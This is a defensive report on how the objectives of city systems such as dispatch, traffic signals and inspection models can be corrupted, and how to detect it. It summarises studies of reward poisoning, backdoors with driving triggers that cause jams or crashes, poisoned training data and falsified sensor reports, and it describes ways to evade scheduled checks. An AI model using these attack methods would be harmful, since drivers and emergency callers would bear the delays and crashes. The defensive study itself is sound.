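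An attack might still work if the attacker can change the rewards by a large total amount. If the controller accepts negative rewards, the attacker could make clearing a queue look harmful. With θ′ = −0.2, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.1, so B ranks higher. But the attacker would also have to falsify B's reward, by 0.5 each time the controller chooses it. Over ten thousand episodes, these changes would add up to about 5,000, and the total would keep growing in proportion to T.

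Misreporting A alone also fails. If the attacker reports A as 0.3 and leaves B at 0.4, a controller that uses the shared feature fits one parameter to both plans. Because A's feature is twice B's, the controller still ranks A higher for any positive value of that parameter.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call this kind of resistance *intrinsic* because it comes from how the features link the actions and needs no special defence in the learning algorithm. Their proof uses an ordinary algorithm with no protection against false rewards, but this does not mean every algorithm is safe. A controller that ignored the shared feature and kept a separate average for each plan would compare 0.3 with 0.4 and choose B.

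Keeping the system's details secret makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The paper gives a two-stage attack for an attacker who has to estimate how the system behaves. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the attack cost grows no faster than T to the power 3/4, where T is the number of episodes. With sixteen times as many episodes, this limit is about eight times as high. The result requires extra assumptions, including a particular kind of learner.

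#### How far the linear assumption holds

Real control problems are rarely linear, so the researchers tried the test on three standard simulated tasks that are not (a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum). They had software learn an approximately linear description of each task, then attacked 100 cases that the test had labelled vulnerable and 100 that it had labelled robust, for up to 20,000 episodes each. Depending on the task, the learner ended up with the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 percent of the vulnerable cases. The attack also succeeded in 7 to 12 percent of the robust cases, which means the test was wrong about roughly one in ten of them.

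More awkwardly for a city, the same task could be judged vulnerable in one run and robust in another, because the software learned a different description of it each time. The verdict applies to that description, and the researchers warn that it may not hold for the underlying task. Traffic also has difficulties that none of the three tasks has, such as queues long enough to block the previous intersection.

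A positive gap is a useful warning, but a negative gap is weak reassurance, partly because each verdict covers only one target policy. An attacker who can't get one policy with small changes to the rewards may settle for another that does nearly as much harm, so the city would have to test every outcome it fears. The test also assumes that the attacker must falsify each reward separately. An engineer who can edit the reward formula can change every future reward at once, and intrinsic robustness offers no protection against that.

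### Backdoors planted during training

Reward poisoning of this kind changes a system's usual behavior, which gives the city a chance to notice, but a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Planting one usually requires access to the training process, so the people to list are those who supply training data, retrain the model or sell it already trained.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, put a backdoor into the controller of a self-driving car designed to smooth traffic. In their simulation, 21 vehicles drove on a 230-metre ring road. Human drivers soon fell into waves of braking and accelerating, which a single well-controlled car could remove in about 50 seconds. To add the backdoor, the researchers retrained that car's controller on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 malicious ones.

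The trigger was a particular combination of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them. A malicious driver in front could produce it by slowing down slightly. One version of the backdoor then made the car brake and accelerate so that the waves returned within about 25 seconds, until some vehicles stopped. Another made the car speed up and hit the vehicle in front, so that the driver ahead could claim on the insurance. This crash happened in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions, whereas the original controller braked in the same situation.

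Without the trigger, the altered controller still removed the waves. Its reward in normal operation fell by at most 1 percent, and in one comparison the averages were 468.2 and 469.2. It would almost certainly pass an acceptance test based on average performance. When Saleh and colleagues trained five copies of their signal controller in the same way, the standard deviation of the average waiting time across copies was nearly 4 percent. Reward and waiting time are different measures, but a 1 percent loss could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs.

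Checking the inputs for unusual values would not help much either, because the trigger was made of ordinary speeds and distances, well within the range that covered 99 percent of genuine data. Two published backdoor detection methods also failed to separate the malicious samples from the genuine ones.

The backdoor in the ring-road car was designed to cause jams and crashes. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes a backdoor in a traffic signal controller instead. The controller normally tries to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles around the intersection. When an attacker triggers the backdoor by driving in a particular way, the controller counts only the waiting time of the attacker's vehicle. In simulation, the backdoor had a negligible effect on normal operation.

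This is a clear example of a corrupted objective. Suppose twelve vehicles on the main road have each waited 30 seconds, and the attacker has just arrived alone on the side street. The approved objective gives weight to the combined 360 seconds of waiting on the main road, but the triggered objective favors the attacker's car, so the side street gets the green light.

From the roadside, this would look much like the priority that many signals give to buses and ambulances. But an authorised priority request normally leaves a record, so a city that keeps such records can compare unexplained green lights with them. By 2026, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* had extended the study of backdoors in learned policies to a real robot, but the evidence for traffic signals still comes from simulation.

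### Training data that disadvantages one group

An attacker may want a system to fail in only one neighbourhood. If the system ranks places for inspection, very few false records can be enough.

A hypothetical city trains its restaurant inspection model on 4,000 past inspections, 1,000 of which found a violation. One district had 200 of the inspections and 60 of the violations, a violation rate of 30 percent. The model recommends a visit where it predicts a rate above 25 percent. Someone with access to the records changes 20 of the district's violations to passes. The district's rate falls to 40 in 200, or 20 percent, and inspectors stop visiting. The city-wide rate falls from 25 percent to 24.5, and only 0.5 percent of the records are false.

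An overall accuracy test would barely show the change, because the district had only 6 percent of the city's violations. If the model missed an extra 30 of every 100 violations there, the share it missed across the city would rise by 1.8 percentage points. The city would have to test the model separately on each district, using records that the attacker could not have reached.

Such a change can also sustain itself. When inspectors stop visiting a district, they stop finding violations there, so the next round of training data contains little to contradict the false records. Many invented complaints could have the opposite effect, sending inspectors to a district more often, where they would find more violations simply because they were looking more. Filing a complaint doesn't require a login, so any member of the public can influence this model.

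The two timing plans suggest why some models are easier than others to turn against one group, although the theorem doesn't cover inspection models. If the model has a separate feature for each district, an attacker can change one district's score without affecting the rest. If it uses only shared features, such as the age of the building and the time since the last visit, the false records also shift the scores of similar restaurants elsewhere, so the attacker needs more of them and the effect is easier to see. Deleting the district's name only partly solves the problem, because other features may reveal the district. It can also hide real differences between districts that the model ought to learn.

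A learned traffic signal controller has the same weakness in principle. An attacker could aim for a policy that matches normal operation except when a queue builds up on the road from one neighbourhood. The attacker would then need to falsify rewards mainly in those situations, and could leave the rest of the training record unaltered.

### False readings with the objective intact

When only the readings are false, blocking their source is the remedy, as with the false records in the dispatch example. A controller that has stopped learning then immediately makes sound decisions again, although the queues take longer to clear.

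Connected vehicles create a new way to send false data. They broadcast their position and speed, and a roadside unit uses these messages to time the traffic signals. A digital certificate shows that a message came from a registered device, but not that its contents are true. Someone who tampers with the transmitter in their own car can therefore send false positions that pass the identity check. The car doesn't have to be on the road, as long as it is within range.

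*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) tested falsified-data attacks on I-SIG, an existing system that calculates signal timing from connected-vehicle data. I-SIG uses a conventional optimisation program and does not learn, so the weakness is not limited to AI. The study simulated one four-way intersection with 400 vehicles an hour for each traffic movement.

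The attacker in this study did not know how I-SIG worked, but could receive the vehicles' messages and the signal's timing because they are broadcast openly. The attacker used 30 simulated hours of this data to build an imitation of the program. Total delay rose by only 1.5 percent when the imitation ran the intersection in I-SIG's place.

The attacker then used the imitation to find which false vehicle would disturb the timing most. Adding one false vehicle each time I-SIG planned its timing raised total delay over five hours by 19 percent, and adding up to ten at a time raised it by 23 percent. The comparison is rough because the first attack falsified arrival time and the second falsified the number of approaching vehicles, but delay clearly did not rise in proportion to the number of false vehicles.

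The cabinet hardware limited the damage. No phase could run for less than 5 seconds or more than 30, and the attacker could not produce conflicting greens or put the signal into flashing red.

Ordinary drivers might have a motive to try something similar. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) simulated groups of vehicles that sent false information to learned signal controllers to shorten their own journeys. Their total travel time fell significantly, but the benefit shrank as more vehicles joined in, presumably because a signal cannot give every vehicle priority at once. That may somewhat limit cheating by drivers, but it would not limit an attacker who only wants to cause delay.

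#### How little the attacker needs to know

Saleh and colleagues gave their attacker much less information and control. At the simulated Cologne intersection, the attacker could observe only one of the four approaches and the current signal phase. The attacker could add false vehicles to the report from that approach but could not remove real ones or alter reports from the other approaches. The researchers compared this attacker with some who knew more and some who knew less, across eight simulated traffic patterns. The figures are average waiting times in seconds.

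| What the attacker knew and did | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Knew nothing, added random numbers of vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Knew nothing, always reported the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Saw one approach and the current phase, and imitated the controller | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Saw the reports from all approaches, and imitated the controller | 16.7 | 26.7 |

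An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and exaggerated vehicle counts as much as possible did at least as much damage as one who had built an imitation of it. In a separate comparison with up to ten false vehicles per lane, having a copy of the trained parameters hardly helped. An attacker with the parameters raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, and one without them raised it to 16.4 seconds. Waits rose much further, to 56.4 seconds, only when the researchers dropped the realistic limits and let the attacker alter any reading in either direction. Keeping the model secret is therefore a poor defence against this attack. It would help more to limit how many vehicles one device can report and how far one approach's count can jump.

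The delay fell almost entirely on other drivers. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, while the average on the other three rose from 3.2 seconds to 14.8. The attacker's approach had a green light 66 percent of the time, up from 46 percent. The average wait for the whole intersection almost tripled, so someone monitoring it would notice a problem, but they would need the figures for each approach to see which drivers were being delayed.

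These results come from a controller that was more susceptible than most. Across five controllers trained the same way, ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 seconds to 11.9. The attack also worked when the researchers raised or lowered traffic by 20 percent. Its relative effect was greatest in the lighter traffic, where 20 false vehicles per lane multiplied the average wait by about seven, compared with about three in the heavier traffic.

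The Cologne attack did proportionally far more damage than the one on I-SIG. The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but limits on green time may be part of the reason. I-SIG had to change phase after 30 seconds, whereas the Cologne controller could choose the same phase again every ten seconds. A city could test a limit on green time in simulation before relying on anything more complicated.

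#### Comparison with fixed timetables

False vehicle counts cannot affect a signal that follows a fixed timetable, because it does not use counts. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) compared fixed-timetable signals with learned controllers at four simulated intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using real peak and off-peak traffic patterns. Their attacker knew nothing about the learned controllers. The attack picked a random signal phase at every intersection and inflated its vehicle count, with five levels of severity ranging from about one extra vehicle to about five.

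Stern and Kiani measured the number of stopped vehicles over 45 minutes and did not report delay. Without an attack, the learned controllers had fewer stopped vehicles than the fixed timetable, both at peak times and off-peak. Their performance worsened as the false counts grew, while the timetable's stayed the same. At peak times, traffic was too heavy for either kind of controller to keep the queues stable.

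Fixed-time controllers are immune to false traffic counts, but someone who can edit the timetable doesn't need false data. The Los Angeles engineers had that kind of access in 2006. Stern therefore goes too far in calling these controllers "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from CCAT, the transport research centre that funded the work.

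A learned controller can outperform a fixed timetable even while under attack. In the Cologne simulation, the learned controller's average wait was 27.2 seconds under the heavier attack, compared with 38.9 seconds for the fixed timetable with no attack. A city should therefore not assume that a timetable is the better choice just because an attacker can't mislead it. A better timetable might have closed the gap, though, and the averages don't show how unevenly the attack spread the delay.

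Stern suggests that neighbouring intersections could share their counts, so that a false one would stand out. The Minnesota simulation did not test this.

### What the simulations leave out

Each of these studies assumes that the system accepts the false data. The largest Cologne attack needs up to 20 invented vehicles in each of two lanes. Saleh and colleagues say this would require either one compromised device that reports for the whole approach or a set of false identities, and they do not claim that a single authenticated car could pass for 20. A simulation can't show whether a real city's equipment would accept such reports, because that depends on how the equipment checks them.

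The simulations also had no control-room staff to notice the queues and no drivers who phoned to complain or took another route. A real attack on this scale might last minutes before someone intervened, or weeks if nobody was watching, and the total harm depends heavily on how long it lasts. Stern and Kiani add that connected vehicles are still rare, so the accuracy of their results depends on their assumptions about how people will adopt these vehicles. They also found human behaviour much harder to model than vehicles.

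Delay to vehicles is only part of the harm. Stern and Kiani expect that drivers stuck in badly timed traffic would have more accidents, but did not measure this. None of the results covers pedestrians or ambulances. The Cologne and I-SIG studies each covered a single intersection, so they could not show whether queues would block the next intersection. In a network like Shanghai's, where one model serves hundreds of intersections, such blocking could outweigh everything these studies measured.

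A city can fill some of these gaps before it installs a learned controller. It can run the controller in a simulator with its own traffic counts, exaggerate the reports from each approach in turn, and record who waits longer. The predicted delays may be far off, but the test would still show which detectors could do the most damage if their reports were falsified, and so which to protect first.

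## Recording the approved version and checking the running system against it

Once a city knows who could change a system's objective, it needs to be able to check whether anyone has. The most direct way is to compare the running system with the approved baseline, the protected record of what the city authorised. This comparison can only find changes to things the baseline includes.

### What to record, and who signs it

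For the hypothetical dispatch system, the record needs to cover the program, the settings table with its weight of 0.5, and the table that gives each type of emergency its severity. The severity table is less obvious, but an attacker who lowered one entry in it would reorder the queue without touching the formula. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard for securing AI systems, requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets that shows how they depend on each other. A city can use this inventory to find tables like the severity table.

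| Part of the system | What the baseline should hold |
|---|---|
| Scoring rules | Program version, every weight and threshold, and the lookup tables that feed the score |
| PLCs | The whole project file, including reusable modules and input and output settings; setpoints and their permitted ranges |
| Learned models | All the model's files, the reward formula with its divisors, the training code and a record of the training data |
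| Language models | The system prompt, the exact model version, any filters and the tools the model may use |
| Anything fetched while running | The address, the expected content and who controls it |

The ETSI standard requires developers to release codes for verifying the model components they share ("shall"), but only recommends that they log changes to prompts ("should"). In a complaint sorter, the prompt is the targeting rule, so a city would do well to require that log in the contract. NIST is also writing security controls that cover model weights and configuration settings, although the part on predictive models was still a draft outline in January 2026 (NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026)).

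Much of the information already exists. NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* suggests collecting it from PLC project files, old design documents and the staff who remember what has changed since installation. It advises starting with the systems whose failure would do the most damage, those that outside companies can reconfigure, and those most exposed to external services.

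The engineer who prepared each entry should sign it, and so should a manager of the service who can confirm that 0.5 is the weight the city wants. Similarly, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied agencies, recommends signing the original data behind AI systems, having whoever makes a later change sign the revision, and recording the history in a ledger that accepts additions but no edits.

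The city should keep one copy of the baseline offline. The FBI advisory on the 2026 PLC attacks recommends keeping backups of PLC programs on removable media in a secure place. The city also needs a clean computer with the right version of the manufacturer's software, or it may be unable to open the project file. It should also keep the baseline secret. The NCSC warns that a complete record of a plant is a valuable target for anyone planning to attack it.

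### What hashes, signatures and attestation prove

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code is 256 bits long whether the file holds one weight or a billion. Changing the 0.5 to 0.6 produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as the first. The city calculates the hash when it approves a file and later compares it with the hash of the installed file. If the hashes match, the files are identical. But a match doesn't show who approved the file, and an attacker who can replace the recorded hash along with the file will pass the check.

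A *digital signature* ties the file to a person or organisation. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. The signature doesn't show whether the content is any good. Old signatures also stay valid. If the city replaced a flawed rule in March, an attacker could reinstall the February file and it would still pass the signature check, so the city has to check the version number as well.

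An AI model usually consists of several files, such as its parameters, its configuration and, for a language model, the rules for splitting text into units. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature for the whole set. The producer calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a *manifest* and signs it. The user first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match the manifest. A city should also reject any file in the folder that is missing from the manifest, since the program might load it.

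The producer should sign a model as soon as training finishes, because an insider could alter it before publication. The user should check the signature just before the model loads into memory, because somebody could swap the file after an earlier check. Retraining or compressing a model produces a new one, which needs its own signature. Signing is practical at least for a large supplier, as NVIDIA has shown by signing every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

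The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well or treats people fairly. If poisoned data put a backdoor into a traffic controller before the supplier signed it, the signature covers the backdoor too. But the supplier can include a signed statement of how it trained the model and on what data, which investigators can use as a starting point if the data later turn out to be bad.

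All of these checks rely on the computer that performs them. *Remote attestation* lets a second computer examine the first, with the help of a security chip in the machine under examination:

1. As the machine starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and sends that hash to the chip.
2. The chip cannot simply overwrite its record. It combines each hash with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value followed by the next program's hash).
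3. The checking computer sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs its current value and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so an altered program cannot restore the expected value once it is running. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an earlier answer. A pass proves that the machine started with the approved software, but it gives little evidence of what has happened in memory since then. Many PLCs, especially older ones, have no such chip.

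### Controlling legitimate changes

Cities have good reasons to change their systems, and an attacker may try to make changes through the same process the engineers use. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the dispatch system's weight on waiting from 0.5 to 0.6. The engineer tests the change on a copy of the system, a dispatch manager approves it, and a separate release program installs it. This process enforces *separation of duties*, which means that the person who writes a change cannot also install it.

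The city can give the release program write access to the table for only thirty minutes per change. With two changes a month, the table is writable for one hour in about 720. An intruder with the release program's password has to act during one of those periods or persuade somebody to grant access again.

The dispatch program should enforce the approvals itself, for example by refusing to load any settings table without signatures from both an engineer and a manager. The fifteen employees on the city's earlier list could still write to the table, but none of them could get an edit accepted alone. The four server administrators could still replace the dispatch program with one that skips the check, which is a reason to run remote attestation from a computer they do not control.

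An operator dealing with a burst water main can't wait for a second signature. For emergencies, a city could let one person move a setpoint within a narrow range, have the change lapse after a few hours, and review it the next day.

CISA and its partner agencies advise passing an AI system's recommendations through the existing change process. Where AI updates control logic directly, they advise adding points at which a person can intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. They also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary program.

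### Checking a PLC before locking it

Since April 2026, the FBI advisory has recommended setting a PLC's physical mode switch to "run". The July update added that owners should validate the project file first, because turning the switch locks in whatever program the controller holds. A utility that set the switch in April without checking the program may have locked in an altered one.

The July guidance combines two ways of comparing the running program with known-good logic. The manufacturer's integrity tool can detect a difference, and an engineer comparing the programs by eye can judge whether it is a harmless comment or a missing high-level alarm. The engineer should open the reusable modules, where the 2026 intruders made changes, rather than just confirm that the main program still calls them.

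Input and output settings need the same attention because they connect names in the program to physical wires. If someone changed them so that "tank 1 level" referred to the sensor in tank 2, a pump would respond to the wrong tank's level even though the program's logic was unchanged.

For controllers with a software lock instead of a physical switch, the advisory recommends turning on the manufacturer's programming protection. It also recommends that owners monitor network traffic for commands that change a controller's mode or program. For longer-term improvements, WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026), a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing centre, refers utilities to a list of twenty secure coding practices for PLCs. Those listed as most relevant in the notice include integrity checks and checks that input values are plausible.

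Even in the run position, operators can usually change setpoints from their screens, because they need to do so every day. The city therefore has to compare setpoints with the baseline separately.

### How often to check, and which copy

If the city checks once a week and an attacker strikes at a random moment, the next check comes three and a half days later on average. In the dispatch example, the affected district makes about 350 calls in that time. With an hourly check, the average delay is half an hour, or about two calls. Hashing a settings table takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to wait a week. Reading a PLC program line by line takes an engineer's time and perhaps a site visit. A city might do that a few times a year and run the manufacturer's tool daily.

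Checks at fixed times are easy to avoid. If an attacker installs the corrupted rule at 6 p.m. every day and restores the approved file at 8 p.m., a check at 3 a.m. will never find it. One check a day at a random time has a 1 in 12 chance of finding it, and the chance that 30 such checks all miss is (11/12)³⁰, or about 7 percent. It is better still to check whenever the file changes and whenever the program loads it.

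The stored file may also differ from the settings the computer is using. A dispatch program might read its settings at startup and then run for months, so an attacker could change a setting in memory without changing the file. A change to the file may have no effect until the next restart, and a file check could catch it before it affects any calls. The city therefore needs to check both the file and the settings in memory.

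Checking memory is harder because much of it, including the queue, changes legitimately from second to second. The comparison must cover only the parts that should stay constant, such as the weights and the model's parameters. For a PLC, the copy to check is the program in the controller, which may no longer match the project file on the engineer's computer.

### Systems that keep learning

A traffic controller that learns from each day's traffic has a new parameter file every night, so its hash will never match yesterday's. The simplest solution is to let a copy learn while the live version stays fixed, then test and approve a new version every few weeks. The controller will then adapt more slowly to changes such as roadworks or a new school. ETSI similarly recommends that developers test major updates as though they were new models.

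If the live system has to keep learning, the city can still hold the rest of the system constant, including the reward formula, the training code and the list of permitted data sources. Each night, the system can record the hashes of the old parameters, the day's data and the new parameters. If the software gives identical results from identical inputs, an auditor can then repeat the update and check whether it produces the same file. This would expose direct edits to the parameters but not reward poisoning, because repeating the calculation with the same false rewards gives the same bad policy.

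The training data therefore need their own protection. The NSA guidance recommends storing them in a signed database in which every lasting change becomes a new entry, and abandoning a training run if the database fails its certificate check. In the earlier restaurant example, somebody who changed 20 violations to passes would leave 20 new signed entries. The database does not protect against an inspector who files a false result originally.

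Limiting how much the system can change in a day is useful, but an attacker can easily get around the limit by making small changes over many days. If the dispatch weight could adjust itself by up to 1 percent a day, an attacker could push it from 0.5 to just over 1.0 in 70 days, and the less severe call B would then rank above call A. The NSA guidance treats slow change as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt change as more likely to be an attack, which is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker could exploit it. To catch gradual change, the city should compare the live version with the last one a person approved, not only with yesterday's.

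### When every file matches and the objective has still changed

Suppose the dispatch program adds a small correction to each call's score to allow for roadworks. It downloads the corrections every morning from a mapping contractor, and the signed settings file contains the address of the contractor's server. The correction for call A's district is normally 0, but an intruder at the contractor changes it to −1.

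The next morning goes like this:

1. The security chip reports that the machine started with the approved program, which is true.
2. The program checks the hash and signature of the settings file, and both are valid.
3. The program downloads the corrections, including the −1.
4. Call A scores 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 and call B scores 7.5, so the next crew goes to B.

None of the checks malfunctioned. The hash covered the address of the corrections, but not the corrections themselves.

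The NSA guidance describes the same weakness in training data, where researchers call it *split-view poisoning*. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses. When a domain on such a list expires, anyone can buy it and replace its content without changing the list. For one dataset, an effective attack could cost as little as $60.

For datasets, the remedy is to record a hash of the content as well as the address, and to discard any download that doesn't match. The dispatch system could do the same, and use the last approved table when a download fails. This would work if the corrections change monthly. If they change hourly, nobody can approve each version, so the city would have to limit the values instead. If corrections had to stay between −0.25 and +0.25, an attacker could still create a gap of 0.5 by lowering one district's correction and raising all the others. A call from that district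 would then have to wait one extra minute, instead of two, to rank equally with calls from other districts.

A city can find such dependencies by running a test copy with no outside connection and seeing what stops working. It can also have the live program list every value in use after combining all its files and downloads, then compare that list with the baseline. CISA warns that vendors' lack of openness can hide functions that make external connections, and it recommends asking whether a product can work without constant internet access. ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre, notes that relying on an external service also makes the system harder to isolate during an incident.

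Hosted language models have the same problem. If the city's settings file specifies the "latest" version of a model, the vendor can replace the model without any change to that file or the prompt.

### How the comparison itself can fail

The first baseline may already contain the attack. If a utility made its first baseline in 2025 from a controller still running the code planted in the 2023 PLC campaign, it would have approved the attackers' program, and every later comparison would have passed.

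The first baseline therefore needs evidence from outside the running system. The NCSC guidance recommends asking whether a record is complete, whether engineers recognise it as accurate, whether it agrees with other sources, and when it was produced. The installer's original copy is useful even if it is out of date, because engineers then only have to explain how the running system differs from it. Backups need the same scrutiny, since restoring one made after the intrusion would bring the malicious logic back. Nobody can check a learned model by reading through it, so the city would have to retrain it from archived data it trusts or rely on tests of its behaviour.

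A thief with the private signing key can sign anything, and the result will look authentic. Keeping the key in a hardware device that does not release it makes theft harder, and requiring two signatures from separately stored keys means a thief must steal both. The Coalition for Secure AI describes certificates that expire soon after signing, which leave little of lasting value to steal. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes public logs of signing events, which a city could watch for signatures that its staff did not make.

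An intruder may also control the computer that does the checking. Stuxnet did this at Natanz by replacing a component of the software that engineers used to read programs from the controllers, and the replacement hid the malicious code from them. An attacker with administrator control of an office network could do something similar to a city's checking tool, or make it report no problems. The city should run the checks from a separate computer that has its own accounts and is used for nothing else, and treat a missing report as an alarm.

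The hardest failure to catch is a malicious update that the supplier itself has signed. The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is a better example of this than of a leaked key, which is how the Coalition for Secure AI cites it. The attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its network-management software, and the company then signed the finished product with its genuine key. Customers who checked the signature could confirm that the software came from SolarWinds, but the check could not reveal the malicious code.

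ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it, and to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. A city could hold each update on a test machine for a week, but during that week the live system would lack any security fixes in the update. If the city's own signed settings override the supplier's defaults, it can install an urgent patch the same day without accepting new weights. The patch could still contain code that ignores those settings, and the surest way to find out is to test the system's decisions.

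## Detecting a changed objective from what the system does

A corrupted objective does harm only by changing decisions, so a city can look for the change in the decisions. This works even when the files match the approved baseline but the baseline was wrong. Some of these tests take almost no effort and finish in seconds, while others need weeks of records or staff to measure something by hand in the field.

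### Test cases with known answers

The easiest test is to run the system on invented inputs for which the city has already worked out the right output. For the hypothetical dispatch system, someone could write two calls that differ only in their district, each with severity 6 and four minutes of waiting. Under the approved rule, both score 8. If an attacker has subtracted a point from one of the two districts, that district's call will score 7. If the attacker has instead raised the weight on waiting, both calls will score 12.

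The test cases should include combinations that rarely occur in real records. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) shows why, using small neural networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. A request must go to a physicist if it breaks any of four written rules. In the training data for four of the networks, one rule was broken only when another was broken too, and these networks learned to ignore the first rule. They missed every request in the test set that broke that rule alone, but made no mistakes on the other kinds of request. They would have scored perfectly on test cases drawn from the training records, because no request in those records broke that rule alone.

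Nusrat and Nusrat then ran 21 networks on about 400,000 requests, most of them spread over the full range of possible values, and compared each decision with the written rules. This took 0.4 seconds. Networks with a suppressed rule or a shifted threshold made at least 10,523 errors each, while healthy networks made no more than 3. Three networks with a hidden trigger made 354 to 473 errors. None of the requests contained the trigger, so these were stray mistakes that a more careful attacker might avoid.

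This kind of test needs a rule exact enough for a computer to check. Dispatch has such a rule, but traffic signals don't, because nobody can say which signal phase is right for every mixture of queues. For a learned traffic controller, the city can test simpler expectations, such as that any road with a long queue gets a green light when the other roads have none.

The city can run such tests without the vendor's model files. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited clinical prediction networks by sending them inputs and studying the outputs. A few lines of ordinary code worked just as well once a person knew what kind of fault to look for. The language model also reported the networks' accidental quirks as faithfully as their planted faults, so a person had to judge which findings mattered.

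Test calls should look like real ones and arrive at varying times. If they all come at 3 a.m. from the same telephone number, an attacker can make the system follow the approved rule for those calls and the corrupted rule for all others.

### Replaying live inputs through the approved version

The city can also record the inputs that reach the live system, feed them to a separate copy of the approved version and compare the outputs. This tests the system on real cases. If the system uses a fixed formula, the outputs should match exactly, so the city doesn't need statistics to detect a change. The outputs for all 100 of the day's calls from the affected district would differ by one point, and the first difference would be enough to raise an alarm.

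It is better to compare scores than the order in which crews left, because the corrupted rule often leaves that order unchanged.

A replay cannot reveal a falsified input, because both versions receive the same false data and produce the same output. It can also miss a corrupted download, such as the altered roadworks corrections, unless the copy uses the last table that a person approved.

Comparing traffic controllers takes more care because each choice of signal phase affects the queues that follow. If the approved copy ran a whole simulated day by itself, its queues would soon differ from the live controller's, and different choices would then be little evidence of a changed objective. The comparison should instead start the copy from the recorded queues at every decision.

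Language models often give different answers to the same text, so an occasional mismatch is normal. Suppose the city runs the approved copy of the complaint sorter twice, and the two runs disagree on 2 of every 100 complaints. It is then no cause for concern if the live sorter disagrees with the approved copy on 3 of 100, but chance is very unlikely to explain disagreement on 10 of 100 complaints from one housing estate.

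### Tracking outcomes by district and group

Outcomes such as response times can reveal changes that a replay misses, including falsified inputs and a bad rule that somebody approved by mistake. Detection takes longer this way because response times vary a great deal even when nothing has been changed.

In the dispatch example, response times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Suppose the city knows the affected district's normal average from long experience. It wants a false-alarm chance of 0.1 percent per test and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real delay. The number of calls it needs is

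calls = ((3.09 + 1.28) × 4 ÷ delay in minutes)².

The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of calls averaged. The alarm line is set at 3.09 standard deviations above normal because an average exceeds that by chance once in 1,000 tests. A real delay must raise the expected average a further 1.28 standard deviations above the line to be detected nine times out of ten.

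| Average delay in the district | Calls needed | Days at 100 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 77 | Less than 1 |
| 1 minute | 306 | 3 |
| Half a minute | 1,223 | 12 |
| Quarter of a minute | 4,892 | 49 |

Halving the delay quadruples the number of calls needed to detect it. The short delays in the table are the realistic ones, because the corrupted rule delays calls only when crews are scarce. If one in eight of the district's calls waits two extra minutes and the rest wait no longer than usual, the average delay is a quarter of a minute.

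Tracking each district separately makes detection much faster. The same one-minute delay raises the city-wide average by only 0.1 minutes, which would take about 30,600 calls to detect, or 31 days instead of 3. An attacker might also target a group spread across districts, such as callers who need an interpreter, so the city should track groups like that too.

#### Daily variation and repeated testing

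The calculation assumes that calls vary independently. But a snowstorm or a football match delays many calls on the same day, and collecting more calls that day does not average the effect away. Suppose the district's underlying average varies from day to day with a standard deviation of half a minute. The variance of one day's average then rises from 4² ÷ 100 = 0.16 to 0.16 + 0.5² = 0.41. Detecting a one-minute delay takes 8 days instead of 3, and detecting a quarter-minute delay takes 125 instead of 49.

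Comparing the district with the rest of the city on the same day recovers most of this loss, as long as the weather affects all districts about equally. The comparison adds a little variation because the average for the other 900 calls is also uncertain, but detecting the one-minute delay then takes about three and a half days. Storms that hit only one district would still distort the comparison.

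Repeated testing creates false alarms. If the city tests ten districts every day, it runs 3,650 tests a year and should expect three or four false alarms. If it tests them every hour, it should expect about 88 a year. It could keep the daily tests and lower the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 3,650 per test. It would then expect about one false alarm a year, but would need about 360 calls instead of 306 to detect a one-minute delay. That is a fairly small increase, and day-to-day variation is usually the bigger problem.

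#### The cumulative-sum test

A test on a fixed batch of calls is slow to react when the change begins halfway through the batch. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. In the form that Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, include in their review of detection methods, each new measurement updates the total as follows:

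new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − b).

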